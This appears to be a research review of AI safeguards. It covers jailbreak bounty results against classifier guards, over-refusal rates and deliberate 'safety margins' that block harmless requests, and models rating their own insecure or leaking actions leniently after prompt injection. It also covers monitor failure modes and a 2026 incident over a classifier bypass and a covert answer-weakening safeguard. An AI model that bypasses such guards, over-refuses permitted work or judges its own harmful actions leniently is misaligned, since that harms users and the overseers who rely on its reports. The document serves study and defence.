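| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade with a small classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
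| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

If attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, one find is compatible with an expected count between 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing these bounds by 0.198 million queries gives the interval in the last row. Thirteen finds are compatible with an expected count between 6.92 and 22.23, and dividing by 0.695 million queries gives the interval in the first row. The intervals overlap from 10.0 to 28.1 per million queries, so the final system's true rate could be as high as the oldest system's.

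Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the two systems directly. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities instead of one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance that the final one accounted for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both. This is some evidence of improvement, but chance could easily explain it.

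The evidence is better for the general approach of judging prompts and answers together. The three systems that do this had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. The data provide very little evidence about which of the three is best.

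Even these calculations are too confident, because queries are not independent attempts. One person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and a good idea can lead to several successful attacks. The trials also used different models. The older guards protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the comparison between the first two systems is still fair, because the guard matters more than the model behind it. For the two cascades, they also replaced half the questions, changed the rewards and gave participants practice questions with their marking lists.

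Discovery times are also inconclusive. The only serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest minimum time of the four. But each extra find can only lower the minimum, so a trial with a single find has an advantage on this measure. The average discovery time for the cascade with a small classifier was longer, at 33 hours.

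Results for universal jailbreaks look more favourable. Against the older guards, bounty hunters found four attacks that drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, after an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the final system. For the cascade with a small classifier, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no attack from the bounty matched an unguarded model's detail on all eight questions, which is harder for an attacker to achieve than half the detail.

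Bounty hunters sent that system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system has faced about a third as many bounty queries, so the failure to find a universal jailbreak in them is weak evidence that none exists.

### Flags on production traffic

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's 0.05% flag rate in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a guard scores real traffic alongside the safeguards already in use. It ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They give comparable figures for the other systems:

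| System | Computing cost (older guards = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation. That comparison uses the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which came from a different system and represents only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the later study, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that figure is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

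The clearest gain is that the final system needs about 43 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. At that cost, a developer can afford to check every exchange, including each step of a long task.

An average over all traffic can hide a much higher refusal rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that their guards increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the newer probe was worse than the external classifiers on harmless science. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and accounted for every flag, a system with an overall flag rate of 0.05% would flag 5% of them. The published figures do not break the rate down by subject, so a laboratory that relies on Claude can't tell how often its queries would be refused.

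### What a bounty can establish

An attacker can have a high chance of success even when the success rate per query is low, because most queries in a bounty are failed experiments and anyone can reuse a jailbreak that works.

The number of hours needed to find a vulnerability is a more useful measure. In the final system's trial, testers found one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. The same Poisson calculation gives a 95% interval from one every 310 hours to one every 69,000. Ten people working full time would expect to find one within a week at the low end of that range, and after more than three years at the high end.

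A bounty's results also depend on how motivated its participants are. Sharma and colleagues note that participants were paid as soon as their answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. To address this, the later trials had a higher maximum reward and a bonus for answers that reached 75%. A state or criminal group could still have far more to gain than $35,000, as well as better tools and more time.

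Anthropic developed the guard and also made many of the decisions that determine the test result, including choosing the questions, defining success and building the automatic grading. In the 2025 trial, participants scored points by exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that mentioned enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the test. Such exploits could make a guard look worse than it is, but grading against a list of expected details can also miss a dangerous answer that uses an unexpected method. Anthropic did publish the vulnerabilities and the outside experts' success, which a company interested only in a good score could have left out.

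Independent tests reduce reliance on the developer. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, describes one in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques on each of four models, and counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or for Claude Fable 5, which has its own safety classifiers. With no successes in 1,500 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.2%, but this applies only to attacks drawn from the same collection, and a bounty hunter can invent a new attack. FAR.AI therefore says meeting its standard "does not make a model secure".

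AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's newest published result, from 23 November 2026, is that the way evaluators select attacks can make a test of a monitor misleading. Outside testers also depend on the developer for early access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI a chance to test it first.

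All the questions in Anthropic's trials concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This subject favours a guard because most people never need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. In cybersecurity, the same code can help a defender test a network or an attacker break into it, so a guard may have to block much more legitimate work to catch as many attacks.

The trials also measured only whether forbidden information reached the person asking for it. They did not test the other sense of integrity, whether an attacker could alter an agent's instructions or stored data. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a chatbot with preset questions and that their results may not carry over to other settings. In one such setting, an agent rereads a saved answer without the prompt that explains it, so an exchange classifier would have to judge the answer alone,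 as the 2025 output guard did.

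## Experiments in which outputs return as inputs

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability 0.1% at each step, and a guard catches 95% of the breaches. Without the guard, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

With the guard, the chance that a step breaks a rule unnoticed is 0.1% × 5% = 0.005%, and the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 steps is

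1 − 0.99995^1000 = 5%

If the guard also raises a false alarm on 0.05% of harmless steps, roughly the share of production traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged, about 39% of runs will have at least one false alarm. If the operator ends each task at the first flag, right or wrong, only 23% of runs will reach the last step.

### When the steps are not independent

These figures assume that the guard's verdicts are independent. In a loop, the guard may check the same text many times, and it usually gives the same verdict each time. If it misses 5% of bad notes because it can't detect what is wrong with them, it will miss those notes at every check, so the chance that a bad note passes five checks is still 5%. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 0.05^5, or about one in three million. Similarly, when an agent repeats one kind of mistake in different texts, the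 guard tends to catch either all the repetitions or none.

The figures also assume that the agent's error rate stays at 0.1%. If a missed breach remains in the context and raises that rate to 1%, the chance of another miss in the next 500 steps rises from 2.5% to 22%.

### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether error rates rise in this way. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, added its number to a running total and reported the new total.

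A model with constant accuracy p at each step that never corrected itself would complete t steps without an error with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy it would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. Nearly all the models in Sinha and colleagues' first tests got the opening step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

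The longer context or the errors in it might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that an old error did not count twice.

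Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after 100 error-free turns, but they also declined when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake.

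Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Reasoning helps less when the earlier mistake is a full attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check those solutions before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest:

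| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also chose problems that certain open models solved only some of the time, so the drops would probably be smaller on easier problems. But for GPT-OSS-20B the effect was large enough that repeatedly revising its own answer lowered its accuracy, whereas taking a majority vote over independent attempts raised it.

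Testing a model without earlier errors in its context may not reveal which answers are vulnerable to such errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve each problem with and without them. For the small model Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two solve rates was 0.30 after two errors and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.73 after two errors.

### What to do with a flagged mistake

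After a guard blocks an output, the harness determines what the model reads next. It could leave the blocked passage in the history and add a warning. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by telling models outright that the earlier solution was wrong. On most of the benchmarks, accuracy was still well below what it was without the wrong solution.

A safeguard layer can instead remove the passage. Sinha and colleagues found that a model made fewer errors when the software kept only the most recent turns. Their task, keeping a running total, is an easy case because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. On other tasks, the model may need to know what went wrong. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that one model based its next decision on the failed exchange, and it found tentative evidence in real agent sessions that removing the exchange has a drawback.

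An error can even be useful if the history also contains its correction. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines agents that had already recovered from one error without help. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some types may be easier to recover from, which could explain part of this difference.

A guard has to detect an error before it can act on it. A rule about content would not catch an error in the running total, since a wrong total looks like any other number. A program that repeated the addition would catch every error, but it would also make the model unnecessary. Such checks are more useful when a result is easier to verify than to produce, as when a program runs tests on code the model has written.

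Some repeated failures are easier to detect. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. In one example, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. A monitor could stop this with a simple limit on repeated searches.

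### Long conversations and repeated edits

Ordinary conversation can also lead a model to rely on a bad early answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions from six kinds of task, such as writing code or querying a database, and split each into pieces. A language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 65%, compared with 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once. The 39% average drop given in the paper's abstract is presumably an average of the proportional losses.

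The best results for each task fell only slightly, but the gap between the best and worst results grew much wider. Models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early and keep relying on it after the user had supplied the facts. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in performance to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than to a lack of ability. They report that a method for reducing this mismatch made the drop significantly smaller. Under either explanation, a content guard would pass a premature solution because guessing doesn't violate the guard's rules.

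Errors can also accumulate when a model edits a document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model first splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. If it makes no errors, the result is the original ledger. Laban and colleagues chained ten such pairs (20 edits) on real documents from 52 professional fields. A program written for each field scored how much of the original content remained.

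| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Results depended heavily on the field. Seventeen models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Four of the models did slightly worse when given basic tools for reading files and running code. Newer models may do better, since the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

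The losses did not accelerate. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share of the content in every pair of edits as in the first, it would have finished with a score of about 56 instead of 71.5. This may be because each edit took place in a new session, where a model saw only the document and not its earlier replies. Content that is already gone also can't be lost again. But the decline continued, and GPT 5.4's score was below 60 after 100 edits.

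A document often survived several pairs of edits almost intact and then lost much of its content in one, although the average scores suggest a steady decline. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in a single pair a critical failure, and such failures account for about 80% of the total loss. This is encouraging for checker design, because one large change is easier to notice than many small ones. If a checker had caught every critical failure and the model had then succeeded on a second attempt, the average loss for the three best models would have been about 4%.

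That estimate is optimistic because the test's edits cancelled out, so the right answer was always the original document. In normal use, an edit is supposed to change something, and the checker needs a way to identify which parts should stay the same.

Simple rules can detect some of the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a program can detect in a ledger by counting the entries before and after an edit. The strongest models more often changed entries without deleting them. If a £40 payment became £400, a check on the ledger's total would catch the error, but if two payees were swapped, both the count and the total would stay the same. To catch that, a program would have to compare each entry with a saved copy.

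A general-purpose language model is a poor substitute for such a program. When Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to score the similarity of two versions of a document, its scores explained at most 25% of the variation in the specialised programs' scores.

### What summaries leave out

Agents that work for a long time also condense their own history, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The software replaces the older part of the history with a summary and later summarises that summary together with newer material. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each round works from the previous round's output and can only discard more of the original information. The software also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows the next question.

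*KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. If C is the summarising step, there can be two different histories H₁ and H₂ for which

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

Suppose that in one history an employee telephoned the supplier to confirm a new account number, and in another the number came from an unverified email. A summary of either history might read, "The supplier's bank details have been updated." Neither the model nor a guard could tell from that summary whether it was safe to pay. Labels like those in FIDES would preserve the difference, as long as the software attached them to the summary.

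The details that matter to a safeguard are also likely to disappear early. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries first drop exact numbers, exceptions and unusual cases in favour of general patterns. An instruction such as "never send this file outside the firm, except to the auditors" could easily lose its exception or be dropped altogether.

Summaries can affect what an agent does next even when it is unclear what they omitted. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares the next actions of agents given a summary with those of agents given the full history. The largest difference appeared when the agent had nothing left to do. Agents with a summary were then more likely to keep acting or add something unnecessary instead of stopping. If the unnecessary action were a second payment of the same invoice, a monitor with its own record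 of past payments could block it.

### Models that judge their own work

An operator might ask the agent's own model to look for such mistakes. Coding agents already do this when they review their own changes, but a model can be too lenient with work it has just produced.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had 10 models rate code and actions such as forwarding a confidential email. They kept the code or action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the neutral version, it appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it either in the same response or in the next one.

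In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated whether each was correct. Khullar and colleagues then ran the software's own tests to find out which patches worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Who rated GPT-5's patches | Position of the patch | AUROC |
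|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | New conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Same response | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | Previous response | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Same or previous response | 0.99 |

The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve insecure code after a prompt injection had led them to write it. In extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason more did not reliably help.

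The bias depended mainly on whether the code appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and it was strongest when the model had really written the code. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. An operator can therefore avoid most of this bias by putting the action in a new conversation, even if the same model is the judge. This takes more computation, because the software can't reuse its earlier work on the old conversation. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

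The last row of the table shows why a fixed dataset could hide the problem. A developer who tested a judge on another model's patches would measure an AUROC of 0.99, but the judge's AUROC would be 0.89 when deployed to review its own patches.

Starting a new conversation may not remove self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs when comparing several. Khullar and colleagues review earlier work on this tendency. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked it to GPT-4's ability to recognise its own writing, and Wataoka and colleagues traced it to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they find predictable. In 2025, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour the outputs of related models. A guard from another developer is therefore safer than a second copy of the agent's model, though it may still share some of that model's blind spots.

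The separate guard also needs checking, and if another model checks it, that model needs checking too. Comparing verdicts with evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment avoids this problem. Khullar and colleagues could measure the bias because software tests showed which patches worked, and Laban and colleagues could measure lost content because they had kept the original documents.

### Predicting where a sequence leads

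In a long task, an action may break no rule but make a later failure unavoidable, and stopping afterwards may not help. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) use control theory, the mathematics of controlling systems such as aircraft, to build a guard that predicts the consequences of actions and replaces dangerous ones with safer ones.

The method starts with a margin, a number that measures the distance from failure. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative number once the car has hit something. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total price of the items in the cart. Let z stand for what the agent has observed and done so far. The value of z is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does everything it can to stay safe:

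V(z) = max over strategies of (min over time of the margin)

If V(z) is negative, no strategy can avoid failure. To judge a proposed action a, the guard takes the smaller of two numbers, the margin immediately after the action and the value of the situation that follows:

Q(z, a) = min(next margin, V(next situation))

Suppose a car is approaching a wall and can steer in three ways:

| Action | Distance after this step | Smallest later distance, with the best steering | Q |
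|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 5 m | −1 m | −1 |
| Left | 7 m | 3 m | 3 |
| Right | 6 m | 1 m | 1 |

A guard that checked only the next step would allow all three actions, because none of them hits the wall immediately. The predictive guard rejects "straight on" because a crash would then be unavoidable, and substitutes "left", which has the highest Q. If the agent had chosen "right", the guard would have let it continue.

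Nobody can calculate V exactly for most real tasks, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, with about 1 billion parameters, to estimate it. They trained it in a simulator on the outcomes of its actions, such as collisions. The resulting guard, ReGuard, takes a text description of the situation and both detects danger and chooses the replacement action.

In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it controlled the car at every step. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, did so in 39.5%. A guard trained the same way, but with access to the simulator's exact state, reached 85.2%.

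Pandya and colleagues then had ReGuard supervise three other language models and intervene only when it predicted a failure. They compared it with a guard modelled on Llama Guard and trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. The other guard had the fewest crashes, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, and a real car in motion can't simply be halted that way. Models supervised by this guard reached the goal no more often than unguarded ones. Adding a separate recovery strategy to this guard didn't help much, because it often detected danger too late for any steering to work.

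However, ReGuard is far from a reliable detector. It wrongly rejected only about 1% of actions that were still safe, but it missed 44% of the actions after which its own recovery failed, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

The other tests provide weaker evidence. On the shopping task, ReGuard kept the cart within a $50 budget from seven of eight starting positions. Its untrained version did so from five, and GPT-4o matched ReGuard's seven without special training. In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, another language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but Pandya and colleagues had given ReGuard the correct steering action, so the test measured only how well ReGuard could persuade the driver to take it.

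The method also needs a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. It works well for driving and shopping budgets. The harm an office assistant causes may depend on how a colleague interprets an email next week, and both simulating that and measuring the distance from failure would be much harder.

### Whether external checks can stop gradual drift

An unrefereed forum essay objects to checking a model from outside. It argues that a filter on outputs doesn't stop the model's reasoning from drifting, and that a capable enough system will learn to get around any constraint that isn't part of that reasoning. It instead proposes "recursive closure", a set of consistency rules inside the system that would make it discard contradictory plans before acting on them.

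The experiments support part of the objection. A guard that judges each output by its content would pass a wrong total, a premature solution or a ledger with two payees swapped, and later steps would build on the error. The Qwen3 models also show that changing how a model reasons can remove a form of drift.

But the experiments contradict the claim that external measures can't stop drift. Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by changing only the history that the software sent to the model, and GPT-5 became a better judge of its patches when Khullar and colleagues moved them to a new conversation. Most of the damage in the editing experiment came from large, sudden losses, which a checker with a saved copy would have had a good chance of noticing.

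Internal consistency is also weaker protection than the essay suggests. A series of wrong totals can be consistent if each follows from the last. When Sinha and colleagues prompted models to recheck their earlier totals, some did better at first but ran out of context sooner. The reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

The essay's main concern is a system that develops goals and conceals them. These experiments measured mistakes and did not test for concealed goals, and a model trying to avoid detection might behave very differently. The essay's own evidence is inconclusive because it describes tests of a prototype without giving success rates or comparing it with an ordinary guard. The prototype also evaluates candidate outputs before the system releases them, so in practice it is an external check.

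One of the essay's formulas compares each state of the system with the previous one and triggers an intervention if the change is too large. A slow drift could escape this test indefinitely. With a limit of 5% per step, a document that lost 1% of its content at each step would never trigger an intervention, even though 63% of the content would be gone after 100 steps. If the checker compared each version with the saved original instead, the loss would exceed the limit at the sixth step.

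## What happened in deployed systems in 2026

Incident reports describe safeguards under real conditions, with paying customers and governments that can intervene, but they are selective because the company responsible usually decides what to publish and assesses its own fix. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. This case is unusually informative because officials, journalists and users also described it, and some of their accounts conflict.

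### A margin of blocked harmless requests

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, so it needed more safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

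The safeguards include trained refusals, later analysis of misuse, and a set of classifiers, which are the part users notice. When a classifier flags a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these blocked harmless requests the safety margin, and made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

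A wide margin between the blocking threshold and the scores of clearly harmful requests helps a classifier catch disguised ones. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and clearly harmful ones score at least 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would catch them all. But if an attacker found a wording that lowered every score by 0.2, a harmful request that normally scored 0.85 would pass. With a threshold of 0.4, the classifier would still block it. The wording would then release only requests that normally score between 0.4 and 0.6, most of which are harmless, so a bypass would not prove that anyone obtained something dangerous. A disguise that lowered scores further could still release harmful answers.

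In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic listed what the cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
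| Benign | Debugging | Allow, though the margin may catch some |

The safety margin inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic conceded in its launch post that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users complained about this from the start. Rerouting requests to an older model reduces the inconvenience, but how well it protects depends on how much less capable that model is and how well its own safeguards work.

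### Safeguards that users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards limited help with developing frontier language models, the most capable models of their time, without notifying users. Willison (2026) drew attention to it on 10 June by quoting the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic would make the answers to these requests less effective, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activations, rather than hand the requests to another model.

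Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic and received all the interventions, the safeguard would weaken at least 30% of their answers. Companies that develop language models probably send more traffic than most, which would lower the percentage.

After widespread criticism, Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June and apologised in a statement to WIRED. Anthropic's account for developers, which Willison also quoted, gave its reasons for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to launch sooner with very few false alarms.

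This argument has some merit, because attackers learn from which attempts fail. But a user who receives a weak answer can't tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake caused it, and so has no reason to report a false alarm. Outsiders would therefore have struggled to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few false alarms. The problem is worse when a model's outputs return to it. A coding agent might save a deliberately weakened answer in a file and build on it for hours, with no record of the change.

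Anthropic said flagged requests would from then on fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

### From the export order to the return

On 12 June, the day after the reversal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

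Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Washington time. The rule was simple, but it depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably check in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering him at 9:59pm, and an error message recommended Opus 4.8. Blocking everyone kept out all the users the order barred, but it also blocked every American customer unnecessarily.

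On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the less guarded model, to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place (Fortune, 2026). The government could approve Mythos 5's users one organisation at a time, which was impossible for a public product such as Fable 5.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day with a retrained classifier. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

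### Conflicting accounts of what Amazon found

The government held that the bypass gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos 5, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). If that was right, the safeguards had failed at their main purpose.

Anthropic described the bypass as a minor intrusion into the safety margin. By its account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested (at least eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5) could produce the same demonstration.

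These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because the same technique might have obtained more from Fable 5 on harder problems. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but its post does not include success rates or the conditions of the comparison.

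An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions", according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* cites one person familiar with the matter as saying that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns with senior officials.

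Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the government's fullest public explanation of the order at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He also said that an order of this type did not require review by other agencies, and there had been none.

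If the government evaluated the risks independently, it apparently changed its mind quickly. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment, according to Dawn. Both accounts could be true, since a new attack can change a reasonable assessment within days. But only one unnamed source reported the approval, and Kessler did not describe the later evaluation in detail.

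The parties also disagree about how Anthropic responded to the warning. Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes to remove the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the concerns. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Their evidence is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with it.

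Outside critics focused on the order. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from research on the models. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

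### What the retrained classifier achieved

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. This figure applies only to the reported technique. A different technique, or a sufficiently changed version of this one, could succeed much more often.

An attacker could also keep trying the original technique, but Anthropic says the few answers that pass may not contain enough detail to help. Anthropic monitors for patterns of misuse, which a long run of similar requests might reveal.

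Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a better classifier and how much from a lower threshold, which would have blocked more harmful and harmless requests alike.

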